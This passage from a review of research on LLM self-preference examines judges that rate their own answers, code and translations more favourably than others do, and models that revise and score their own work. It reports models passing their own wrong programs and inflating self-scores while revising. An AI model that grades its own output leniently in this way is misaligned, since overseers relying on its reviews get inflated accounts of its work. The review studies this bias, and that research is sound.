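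GPT-5's favoritism can't easily explain the remaining 4.18, because GPT-5 had only one vote and a wrong program needed at least two others to pass. More likely, the other judges also had trouble spotting GPT-5's failures. The committee's ratios for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 4 Maverick were 0.41 and 0.48, as one would expect if weaker models' programs fail in more obvious ways. The five judges also agreed with each other more than chance would predict on tests that every generator had failed. Because the right verdict on those tests was always "fail", the extra agreement can only have come from shared errors.

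### One answer, several judges

Another way to deal with quality is to keep the answer fixed and change the judge. Ansari and colleagues used 620 questions that US physicians had submitted to a medical search service. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba answered each question, and each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. The measure of bias is

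average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

where rank 1 is best. If the other judges put an answer fifth on average and its own model puts it third, the bias is +2. A good answer gets good ranks from everyone, so its quality cancels out.

All eight judges favored their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at +2.94, followed by GPT-5.6 Terra at +2.22. Claude Opus 5's bias was +0.97 and Qwen3.8 27B's was +0.32. Sol's win rate and overall ranking imply that it placed its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges placed them at about 4.7.

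These differences between judges partly reflect how much room each one had to favor its own answers. The other judges already put Claude Opus 5's answers at about 2.0 on average, so its bias could have been at most about 1.0, and it came very close to that limit. They put GPT-5.6 Sol's answers lower, which left GPT-5.6 Sol more room to raise them.

The average is also slightly inflated, because a judge that moves its own answer up pushes the others down. If each of eight judges moves its own answer up by x places, it lowers the other seven by x/7 on average, and the measured bias is x + x/7. An average of 1.22 therefore corresponds to an actual shift of about 1.07 places.

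The result held up when the experimenters changed the setup. Without the list of grading criteria, the average was 1.26 on a sample of 100 questions. In 200 simulated doctor-patient consultations, the average was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw. The medical specialty made no clear difference.

Scores showed self-preference less consistently than ranks did. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, which alone would suggest a bias against itself, but it still ranked them above 93.7% of competitors. This can happen if Terra grades harshly in general.

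However, comparing judges' scores for the same answer doesn't show which judge is right. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol's answer includes a new treatment guideline that the other judges don't recognize, so they mark the answer down. Sol would then be measured as biased because it judged correctly. Sol may also write with a certain kind of thoroughness and reward it in any model's answer. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers when the paper appeared, so the experiment shows that judges score their own answers higher than other judges do, but not that this preference is harmful.

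### Replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's

The strongest criticism of this research is that many experiments count a judge's uncertainty as favoritism. A model that couldn't answer a question may also be poor at telling which of two answers is right, so it may vote almost at random. Each random vote for its own wrong answer then counts as harmful self-preference.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this with a control. They took questions on which the judge's answer was wrong or worse than a reference answer. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that had also lost to the same reference answer, and asked the judge again. With the judge's own answer gone, it has no self to prefer. The measure is the average of

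s(own, reference) − s(replacement, reference)

over these questions, where s is the probability that the judge votes for the first of the two answers, averaged over both orders. If several other models had also failed the question, the experimenters averaged over their answers.

Two judges on the math problems show what the control can do:

| Judge on MATH500 | Votes for its own wrong answer | Excess over the control | Wrong answers tested |
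|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1% | +20.0 points | 20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.6% | −5.1 points | 144 |

By the usual measure, both models have harmful self-preference. But Llama 3.2 3B voted for other models' wrong answers even more often than for its own, about 36% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B voted for other models' wrong answers only about 34% of the time, so 20 of its 54 points are still unexplained. (The 54.1% isn't comparable with the 86% that Chen and colleagues found for the same model. They counted final verdicts and gave each opponent equal weight, while the 54.1% is an average of voting probabilities.)

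Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier sets of experiments in this way, with 16 models and nine datasets. Across 37,448 pairs of answers, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. In 44% of the experiments, the bias was zero or negative, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

On general requests, the smallest Qwen2.5 model gave its own worse answers a probability of 49.8% and other models' worse answers practically the same, which confirms the suspicion that it was guessing. Its score of 41.7 points in *Beyond the Surface* therefore probably did not reflect favoritism.

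But results varied widely around the average of 10.4%. Qwen2.5-72B kept between 31% and 40% of its measured self-preference on math, factual questions and code. Gemma 2 9B had an excess of 22.9 points on general requests. Llama 3.3 70B had an excess of 23.3 points on factual questions but none on math, so a model can be biased on one kind of task and not on another. The larger models, which are more likely to be used as judges, generally kept more of their bias than the smaller ones.

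The control is also imperfect, because two answers that both lost to the same reference may not be equally bad. This matters most for summaries, where GPT-4 preferred other models' losing summaries to its own by about 18 and 23 points on two sets of news articles. The other models were DeepSeek-V3 and two models with 405 billion parameters, all much newer than GPT-4, so they may simply have written better summaries. The comparison is cleaner for math, where both losing answers are simply wrong.

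A second weakness is that other models decided which answer was worse for summaries, translations and general requests, so a mistaken label could make a justified preference count as a harmful one. The tests were also small where they matter most. The result for Qwen2.5-72B on math comes from 20 wrong answers. Nearly all the judges were models from 2024 or earlier, with no reasoning models among them.

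Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the analysis using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and got similar results with more uncertainty. This helps rule out shared errors as the explanation for the remaining bias.

The control also casts doubt on a proposed remedy, which is to have judges reason step by step before giving a verdict. Chen and colleagues had found that this made judges choose their own wrong answers less often. For Qwen2.5-7B on math, the rate fell from 57% to 19%. With the control in place, the benefit was inconsistent, and reasoning increased the bias of some Qwen models. Pombal and colleagues found no benefit on IFEval. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 0.98 in its default setting and between 1.55 and 1.63 when they set its reasoning effort to low, medium or high, although its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%. Reasoning can reduce a judge's errors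 and still raise the ratio if it removes a larger share of the false passes on other models' work than on the judge's own.

### How large the bias is

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) takes this debate to suggest that most reported self-preference may come from measurement flaws. That is a fair reading for small, older models, because a model that can barely judge the answers can get a high self-preference score on the older measures without favoring its own.

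Applying the 10% figure to current models would be a mistake. GPT-5's ratio on code already compares its own failures with other models' failures, and it stayed well above 1 when both models had failed the same test. For GPT-5 on code, the evidence supports a false pass rate several times higher on its own work than on comparable work by others, but not 20 times higher. The Claude 4.5 models' false pass rates on code were 13 to 16 points higher for their own failures, but nobody has reported the same matched test for them, so part of that gap may be a difference in difficulty.

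For simple instructions that a program can check, the bias is small and often indistinguishable from zero. For open-ended medical answers, all eight models from 2026 ranked themselves higher than their peers ranked them, but without verdicts from physicians we can't tell how much of this is error. On HealthBench, Claude and Llama models graded their own outputs no more leniently than those of other models, which is also evidence against self-preference being a fixed trait of all language models.

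None of these experiments used research reports. The differences were largest on code, and deciding whether an experiment supports its conclusion is more like predicting whether a complicated program will work than like checking for commas. A laboratory can't estimate its own reviewer's bias from a published average. It would need to collect known failures by its own model and by other models on the same tasks, and count how many of each the reviewer accepts.

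## Experiments on what causes the preference

A judge might favor its own text because it recognizes it as its own. It might instead favor any text that it finds predictable, as its own text usually is. If the prompt labels each text with its author, the judge might be reacting to the label. Researchers have tested these explanations by training judges to recognize their own writing, comparing verdicts on more and less predictable text, and attaching false author labels.

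### Recognition

Panickssery and colleagues took 1,000 articles with human-written summaries from each of two news datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize the same articles, then showed each model its own summary next to one by another model or a person. They asked the model which summary was better and, in a separate prompt, which one it had written.

When shown two summaries, GPT-4 picked out its own 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from human-written ones. When shown a single summary, GPT-4 nearly always denied having written it, even when it had, while the other two models tended to say they had written every summary.

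The models also preferred their own summaries, and quality can't explain all of it. Suppose GPT-4 assigns its own summaries an average probability of 0.7 against GPT-3.5's, while GPT-3.5 assigns its own 0.6 on the same pairs. These add up to more than 1, so at least one model is overrating its own summaries. The actual scores also added up to more than 1 for each pair of models.

To test whether self-recognition causes self-preference, the experimenters fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, using 500 articles for training and the other 500 for testing. Both models then recognized their own summaries with over 90% accuracy. Their self-preference increased roughly linearly with their self-recognition, and training on one news dataset had the same effect when the models were tested on the other.

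Fine-tuning of any kind might have changed self-preference, so the experimenters also trained models on unrelated tasks. Some learned to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one. Others learned to always answer "1" or to answer at random. Self-preference in these models was still about what their self-recognition scores predicted. Better writing after fine-tuning didn't explain the preference either, since judges slightly preferred the summaries written before fine-tuning.

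Panickssery and colleagues call this evidence for a causal link, but not proof. Fine-tuning changes many things in a model at once, and control tasks rule out only the alternatives they test. One alternative explanation is confidence, because training on recognition made the models more confident in their choices. Both measures are average probabilities, so confidence alone can raise both. A judge that assigns 0.55 to its own summary in 80% of pairs and 0.45 in the rest averages 0.53. If it makes the same choices with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it averages 0.74.

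Order effects make the results harder to interpret. Llama 2 reversed most of its choices when the summaries swapped places, so its self-preference consists mostly of small shifts in probability that seldom changed its choice. When the experimenters excluded every reversed choice, they still found self-recognition and self-preference, but the results from the two datasets were less similar. Roytburg and colleagues found no excess self-preference in GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 after applying a control that used summaries by newer models.

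### Familiarity

Perplexity measures how poorly a particular model predicts a text. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens, perplexity is 1 divided by the nth root of the product of these probabilities. If a model gives each of four tokens a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2. If it instead gives the last token a probability of 1/32, the product is 1/256, its fourth root is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. Models mostly generate tokens to which they assign high probability, so a model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model.

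In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) tested whether this is why judges favor their own text. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' responses, and had eight models from 2023 judge the same pairs.

GPT-4 had the largest self-preference. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its response, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. Some of this 52-point gap may come from noise in the human votes. People preferred GPT-4's response in 1,960 of the 2,238 cases, and a second voter might well have reversed some of the other 278.

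Next, the experimenters grouped pairs by the difference in perplexity, or how much more surprising one response was to the judge than the other. Within each group, they compared how often the judge and the human voters chose a given response. Of the six judges for which they could do this, four favored predictable responses more strongly than people did. For the same difference in perplexity, those four chose the more predictable response about as often when another model had written it as when they had, so authorship seemed to have little additional effect.

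The explanation doesn't fit every judge. One of the four, oasst-pythia-12b, followed perplexity more closely than people did but slightly underrated its own responses. GPT-4, the most biased judge, isn't among the six, because the experimenters couldn't get the probabilities they needed from it. They added Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which also followed perplexity more than people did, but the dataset had no human votes on those models' own responses.

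This is also a correlation. *Who Judges Matters* cites other work from 2024 that links likelihood to biased judging, but predictable text may differ from surprising text in other ways, such as a more conventional layout. An experimenter has to change the text to separate the causes.

### Disguising the text

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) reworded judges' answers to make them harder to recognize. They used multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. Each model gave its choice and a short explanation, then judged its answer against another model's. They focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right. In those cases, judges were much more likely to favor an answer they identified as their own (correlation of 0.63).

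A model outside the panel of judges then replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. All five judges in the main experiment chose the correct answer more often after the change. So did four more judges:

| Judge | Correct verdicts when its own answer was wrong | After word swaps | Recognition of its own answers | After word swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
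| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Thirty annotators compared 500 answers before and after the swaps and found no difference in quality. Judges reacted less to the same swaps in other models' answers than in their own.

But the experiment doesn't show that lower recognition caused the improvement. Mistral Small gained the most, although it hardly ever recognized its own answers to begin with. When Mahbub and Feng rewrote Llama 3.3 70B's code in a different style, its correct verdicts against GPT-3.5 rose from 23% to 55%, while its recognition stayed at about 14%. (The percentages imply only about 22 cases.) Replacing a model's words with another model's also tends to raise the text's perplexity for the first model, so a preference for familiar text would produce the same result.

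Under both explanations, the preference should shrink if the other answer also sounds like the judge. Mahbub and Feng tested this by having each judge paraphrase its competitor's answer. Instead, judges recognized their own answers more often and chose their own wrong answers more often.

Mahbub and Feng attribute this to the judge choosing the answer it agreed with, since the two answers now differed only in content. That would be a shared error rather than favoritism. A paraphrase that weakened the correct explanation could have added to the effect.

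A judge's preference for its own style can also outweigh its preference for answers it agrees with. In another test, the experimenters swapped the explanations, so each choice appeared with the other model's explanation. The three larger judges became more likely to pick the competitor's correct choice when it appeared with their own explanation. The two smaller judges became less accurate.

### Labels

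*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) uses material with no writing style to recognize. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made 30 selections of the 20 most useful story ingredients from a list of 200 prewritten sentences. The selections differed enough between models that a simple classifier could identify the model 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The same models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, such as originality and coherence.

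Without labels, Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others and GPT-5.5 rated its own 0.86 higher, while Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 lower. But nearly all the judges rated Kimi's selections highly. After the experimenters adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, and left out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores, average self-preference was 0.003 points. Individual judges still varied considerably, so the near-zero average doesn't mean each was neutral.

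All the models chose from the same sentences, so no judge had wording of its own to find predictable. If self-preference comes from familiar wording or from recognizing a style, it should disappear in this experiment. The experimenters count the result as evidence against familiarity, since a judge should find its own choices familiar, but that conclusion seems too strong.

To test the effect of labels, the experimenters matched 40 of each judge's selections with 40 by other models that the judge had rated about the same. The judge saw one selection at a time, described as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Each selection appeared with both labels, so half the labels were false. Judges scored selections an average of 0.43 points higher with the self label than with the other label. The actual source of the selection changed the score by only 0.02 points,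 which could easily be chance.

Six judges gave higher scores with the "self" label than with no label, and lower scores with the "other" label. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, added 0.30 points for "self" and subtracted 0.34 for "other". Claude Opus 4.7 added 0.28 for "self" but barely changed its scores for "other". GPT-5.5 subtracted 0.34 for "other" but left its scores for "self" unchanged. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores with either label, but by more with "other".

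The experimenters repeated the test with 90 model-written research proposals, after another model had rewritten them in a uniform style. On a ten-point scale, the self label raised overall scores by 0.20 points and novelty scores by 0.24, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. Shifts this small matter mainly when proposals have close scores, but they mean a research system could change its ranking of proposals just by telling the judge which ones it wrote.

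Swapping labels gives unusually clear evidence of cause because only the label changes. The results can still vary with the material. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the source labels on summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary labeled as their own on XSUM, but the labels made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail. With real model names, reputation can also affect the results. The label study describes an earlier experiment in which the name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them.

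Hiding names removes the effect of labels, but not the effect of what the judge can infer from the text. Ansari and colleagues found that revealing the names to their medical judges reduced the average bias of 1.22 places by only 0.09, so labels can't explain that bias. But a preference that remains when names are hidden doesn't prove that the judge recognizes its own writing, because the judge could also prefer a text that feels familiar or that it agrees with.

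### Attempts to reduce the bias in a single judge

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* tested 20 models on answers of about equal quality. Eight favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in both presentation orders in 74.1% of cases, compared with a baseline of 43.4% from other models' answers, a bias of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −22.9 points, toward other models' answers.

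The baseline fails to remove general preferences, such as one for long answers, although that is its purpose. It includes every pair of other models' answers twice, designating a different answer each time as the one to be chosen. A judge that picks the same answer both times therefore picks the designated answer once, whatever its preferences, so the baseline corrects only for order effects. A judge that prefers and writes long answers would still appear to favor itself, so the 30.7 points could come from recognition, familiarity or a general preference.

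To reduce the bias, the experimenters had judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This reduced the bias of four judges with a strong self-preference by 31.5% on average, and they could still identify clearly better answers. LongCat's bias fell by 69.9%, so the average reduction for the other three was less than 20%. Nobody has tested whether the improvement remains under Roytburg and colleagues' control.

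Tests of having models write out their reasoning before the verdict have had mixed results. Llama 3.3 70B's excess self-preference on factual questions fell from 23.3 points to 9.7, but Qwen2.5-14B's on math rose from −2.8 points to 18.4. The changes are approximate because the sets of wrong answers differed, but they don't suggest that reasoning generally reduces the bias. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* also found that reasoning sometimes increased the bias slightly.

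Word swaps could also make a judge reject its own answer when it is right. Mahbub and Feng found that six of nine judges became more accurate overall when those cases were included. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell by 2.8%, so it must have done worse when its own answer was right. The evidence that the swaps remove real favoritism is incomplete. On the same reading questions, Roytburg and colleagues used their control and found excess self-preference in only one of three judges, Llama 4 Scout, at 6.5 points. They didn't compare the excess before and after word swaps.

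### What each cause implies for replacing the judge

The evidence is strongest that labels can cause self-preference, because experimenters changed only the label. But labels can't explain the bias in blind tests, where familiarity has somewhat better support than recognition. Some judges favor predictable text even when another model wrote it, and disguising text can help a judge that hardly recognizes its own work. On questions with right answers, agreement with the content may matter more than familiarity or recognition, since judges favored their own wrong answers more when both answers had the same style.

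If labels cause the preference, a laboratory can keep its judge and remove the labels, along with any conversation history that shows who did the work. Switching to a new judge and telling it that "another language model" wrote the text could replace the bonus with a penalty.

If self-recognition causes the bias, any competent judge that doesn't mistake the generator's text for its own should work as a replacement. If familiarity causes it, changing judges may not help, because a new judge trained on similar data or on the generator's outputs may assign the same text a similarly high probability. A laboratory with access to a model's probabilities can check this before choosing the model as a judge.

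If the judge favors an answer because it would give the same answer itself, replacing it helps only if the new judge would answer differently. The laboratory can test this by having the candidate judge solve a sample of the tasks before it sees any other answers, and counting how often it makes the same mistakes as the generator.

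## Experiments in which models revise their own answers

To correct its own answer, a model has to detect that the answer is wrong, find the mistake and produce a better answer. Most experiments measure only accuracy before and after revision.

### The experiments of 2023

Huang and colleagues had models answer questions, critique their answers and answer again. They used datasets on which other researchers had reported large gains from self-correction, including GSM8K (grade-school math problems) and CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday situations). GPT-3.5 answered the full sets, and the other models answered samples of 200 questions.

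| Model and test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds | Known answer decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, math | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-3.5, math | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| Llama 2 70B, math | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | not tested |

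The last column shows that earlier researchers had found gains because they used the answer key to let the model revise only its wrong answers.

When a model is told which of its answers are wrong, higher accuracy on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of self-correction. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a program that ruled out each wrong answer and guessed at random among the rest, with a second guess if needed, would correct half of the mistakes on average. Starting from GPT-3.5's accuracy of 75.8%, it would reach 87.9% without any reasoning. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% with its critiques.

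Without the answer key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell by half after one round of revision. Huang and colleagues point out that the wrong options often look relevant to the question, so asking the model to review its answer can push it toward another option. The wording of the request also matters. GPT-4 Turbo's score on 200 math questions fell by seven in the first round when the prompt told it to report any serious problems, but by only one when the prompt told it to verify the answer and explain. None of the three review prompts tested on that model raised its accuracy.

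### Weak first prompts

A revision can also look useful because the first prompt left something out. In one test of the Self-Refine method, the model had to write a passage using 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt didn't clearly require all of them, but the model was then asked in the critique prompt which words were missing.

When Huang and colleagues repeated this test with GPT-3.5, coverage of the required words rose from 53.0% to 61.1% over seven model calls. When they told the model in the first prompt to include all the words, coverage reached 81.8% in a single call. Revising those better passages with the original Self-Refine prompts lowered coverage to 75.1%. The gain from revision in the first test had come from an instruction that the experimenters could have given at the start.

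Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reviewed the literature up to May 2024 for unfair tests of self-correction. They consider a test fair only if the first answer is the best the model can give with the information available during revision, a standard many studies did not meet. Some researchers asked a model to remove harmful content from its answers without first asking for harmless ones. One system searched the web while revising but not while writing the first answer, so its gains could have come from the search alone.

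Once Kamoi and colleagues set such studies aside, they found no major work in which prompting alone let models reliably correct their answers on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks whose answers are unusually easy to check. For example, a model asked to name politicians born in New York can check each name separately, and one asked to combine four numbers to make 24 can redo the arithmetic. Models could also usually fix their answers when they received reliable external feedback, so Kamoi and colleagues concluded that the main difficulty is producing accurate feedback.

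Their checklist also applies to negative results. Studies reporting that self-correction fails should have used strong review prompts, but most, including that of Huang and colleagues, used simple ones. The models that failed in early studies may therefore have done better with a careful review procedure.

### Self-assessment during revision

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, connected self-correction with self-preference by recording how models scored their own work as they revised it. In the main experiment, six models translated sentences into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, 100 from each language. Each model listed the errors in its translation and revised it, for up to ten rounds. A major error cost 5 points and a minor one 1 point, with a floor of −25. The model kept a revision only if it scored the new version higher than the old one. The measure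 of bias was

self-bias = average of (the model's score for its own text − the true score)

The study usually estimated the true score with an automatic metric that compares a translation with a reference. As a check, a graduate student scored 50 Yoruba translations from each of three models before revision and after ten rounds. GPT-4's bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points, Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6 and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. The student's scores showed no measurable improvement in the translations.

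One sentence was about four-month-old mice that used to have diabetes. GPT-4's version described "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", and both GPT-4 and the human rater scored it −11. After two revisions, GPT-4 had replaced "At this point" with "Presently" and "added" with "elaborated", but the mistaken reference to rats remained. GPT-4 now gave the sentence a perfect score of 0, while the human score was still −11.

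Some of the growth in bias must come from the rule for keeping revisions. If a model's scores contain random errors, a revision that it happens to score too high is more likely to be kept, so the model overrates the versions it keeps. This would happen even if the model had no preference for its own work. The effect also appeared in an experiment without revision, in which Mixtral, an open model, wrote several translations of each sentence and kept the one it scored highest. Its bias was 12.4 points with one translation and 18.5 with 32 to choose from.

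Self-bias in this sense also differs from self-preference, because a judge that overrates everyone's translations would show it too. In a small side test, GPT-4 and Gemini scored another system's translations slightly too low, and their bias rose once they had paraphrased those translations themselves. The rise is consistent with a preference for their own wording, but the paraphrases were also less accurate than the originals, and the models may have missed, when judging, errors they had introduced when paraphrasing.

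The translations did become more fluent and easier to understand over the ten rounds, according to another automatic metric. A research report could likewise become more convincing with each round without becoming more accurate. In the translation experiment, accurate external feedback from a separate program that listed the errors kept the bias lower and improved the translations. However, that program had access to the reference translation, and a laboratory has no such reference for a new result.

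### Gains with newer models

Two years later, Stav and colleagues tested newer models and found that revision usually helped. Combined across models, the gains were statistically significant on every benchmark and largest on SAT puzzles, where answers are easy to check.

| Model | SAT puzzles, before and after | BBEH multiple choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 27.8% → 26.5% |
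| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 35.0% → 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 39.0% → 42.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 42.0% → 47.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 84.0% → 85.1% |

Results were mixed on the hard reasoning problems of BBEH. Accuracy rose by 16.2 points on zebra puzzles, which ask who lives in which house given a list of clues, and fell by 4.3 points on movie recommendations. To see why, Stav and colleagues had two other models rate each of the 23 tasks on how easy its answers were to verify and how much reasoning it required. The average gain correlated with both ease of verification (0.65) and amount of reasoning (0.54).

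The second correlation may reflect the old problem with first prompts. On BBEH, the first prompt described the model as a "precise" answering engine and asked for a short answer or a single letter, while the final prompt allowed it to think step by step. A model that reasons only on its second attempt should gain most on tasks that need the most reasoning, such as zebra puzzles, even if it learns nothing from its critique. The SAT prompts differ less, but only the revision prompt instructed the model to check the clauses one by one. Stav and colleagues kept new facts and hints about the answer out of the revision prompts, but the model could still have benefited from better instructions on how to work.

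On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the first prompt did ask for step-by-step reasoning. Revision raised scores by 1.2 to 7.0 points, and the gains were significant for only two of five models. One was DeepSeek V3.1, which rose from 13.5% to 20.0%. It changed wrong answers to right ones on 15% of the questions and right answers to wrong ones on 8.5%, so it lost most of its original right answers. Random guessing among five options would also score 20%, so this looks more like a change of guesses than a correction of errors.

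Claude Haiku 4.5 had a different problem in Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to help another pick out certain words. It replaced its first clue 98.7% of the time, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models changed their clues less often and scored slightly higher after revision. A revision rate near 100% is a warning sign, and a laboratory can measure it without knowing the right answers.

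Stav and colleagues compared each revised answer only with a single first answer. They acknowledge that they didn't test other ways of using the extra computation, such as generating several independent answers. Their results therefore can't show whether revising an answer helps more than generating another one independently.

### Revision compared with fresh attempts

Experiments usually compare revision with self-consistency, in which a model answers the same question several times independently and the most common answer is chosen. Huang and colleagues compared self-consistency with debate, in which copies of a model read and criticize each other's answers. They ran three copies of GPT-3.5 through two rounds of debate on the full GSM8K test set.

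| Total responses | Debate | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

Debate improved on the 76.7% scored by a single response, but a debate with nine responses did only about as well as a vote over three independent ones.

Responses differ in length, so two methods that generate the same number of responses may use different numbers of tokens. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, counted every token that a model generated, including its critiques, and compared each method with voting that used the same number of tokens. Three versions of Qwen2.5, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, each answered 150 questions from each of two math benchmarks. No method was reliably better than voting in any of the 36 comparisons. Methods were reliably worse in ten, all of which involved a model inspecting its own output.

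On competition math, the largest model got 66.7% of problems right with one attempt, which took 543 tokens on average. After three rounds of Self-Refine, which took 2,627 tokens, its accuracy was still 66.7%. Voting over new attempts with the same number of tokens would have raised accuracy to 73.0%.

Mirzaei also tested Reflexion, which tells a model to try again only if it judges its answer to be wrong. The smallest model judged all 300 of its answers correct and never tried again. The method therefore did no harm in its published form, but the score alone wouldn't have shown that no revision took place.

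These are small models that don't reason at length by default. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, found a similar pattern in stronger models, including Gemini 2.5. On competition math and programming problems, independent attempts did better than the same number of successive revisions. On the math problems, the prompt "Please re-answer." worked better than asking the model to find and fix mistakes.

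The experimenters traced most of the gap to a lack of variety. When models could see an earlier answer, they thought for less time and often produced nearly the same solution again, sometimes word for word. Adding up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code before a question didn't lower accuracy, so prompt length wasn't the cause. However, shorter thinking also made each revision take less compute, so comparing equal numbers of solutions put revision at some disadvantage. When the models received error messages from all the tests, including those normally hidden, revision did as well as independent attempts for two of three models.

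By contrast, Sharma and Chopra (2025) found in *The Sequential Edge* that successive refinement outperformed voting in 43 of 45 settings at equal token budgets. With six attempts at each of the 30 problems in a 2025 math competition, Qwen3-235B got 76.7% right by refinement and 30.0% by voting.

Much of that difference may come from the limit of 4,096 tokens per attempt, which may be too few for a hard competition problem. An independent attempt that runs out of tokens has no answer to contribute to the vote, while a successive attempt can continue from the unfinished work. The advantage was usually below five points on graduate-level science questions, which would fit this explanation if those questions need fewer tokens. If the explanation is right, much of the gain came from letting the model finish its work rather than from correcting mistakes.

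Revision may also work better when the model doesn't revise everything. *CoRefine* (2026) uses a model's confidence to decide when to stop refining. On one set of competition problems, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 11.7 points higher this way than with a vote over 20 attempts, for nearly the same number of tokens. On another set, the method used about a fifth as many tokens as the vote and scored 90.0%, against the vote's 90.6%. A good stopping rule keeps the model from changing right answers, as the answer key did in the flawed early tests, but it uses only information the model has.

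Voting on every question can also waste computation. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, calculated that small models would score higher, with less than a third of the computation, if they voted only on the questions where it helps. This is an upper limit because it assumes perfect knowledge of where voting helps. Their practical version, which relies on signals from a first attempt, cut computation by 36% to 79%.

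A more basic limitation for research is that voting works only when answers can match. Seven of ten attempts at a math problem may give the same number, but ten research reports will never be identical. A laboratory could count how many reports reach the same conclusion, or ask a model to pick the best one, but then the model is again judging its own work. Mirzaei compared picking with voting by having models choose among the same eight answers that the vote counted. The two smaller models did 5 to 17 points worse than the vote. The largest did 1 to 2 points worse, a difference that could be chance.

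### Whether stronger models leave deeper mistakes

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (January 2026) tested separately whether models could detect, locate and correct their own errors. Three models attempted 500 of the harder GSM8K problems, and each then reviewed its own wrong solutions. The paper proposed that stronger models make deeper mistakes.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong solutions | Detected as wrong | Corrected | Corrected after naming the faulty step |
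|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |

DeepSeek, the strongest model, corrected the smallest share of its errors, but it made only 30 errors and corrected five. Three more corrections would have brought it level with GPT-3.5. The 95% intervals run from 6% to 35% for DeepSeek and from 20% to 34% for GPT-3.5, so the data are compatible with no difference between the two models.

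The models also had different errors to correct. The problems that a model with 94% accuracy gets wrong are probably harder than those that a model with 66% accuracy gets wrong, and errors on harder problems are harder to correct. Any mistakes in the answer key would also make up a larger share of a strong model's apparent errors, and no review could fix them. A better test would give all three models the same wrong solutions.

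The direct evidence for "deeper" errors is even weaker. Each model classified its own errors as calculation mistakes, faulty logic or misreadings of the problem, although Claude 3 Haiku recognized only a tenth of its wrong solutions as wrong. DeepSeek's reported shares of 44%, 33% and 22% don't correspond to whole numbers out of 30, so they apparently describe only some of its errors.

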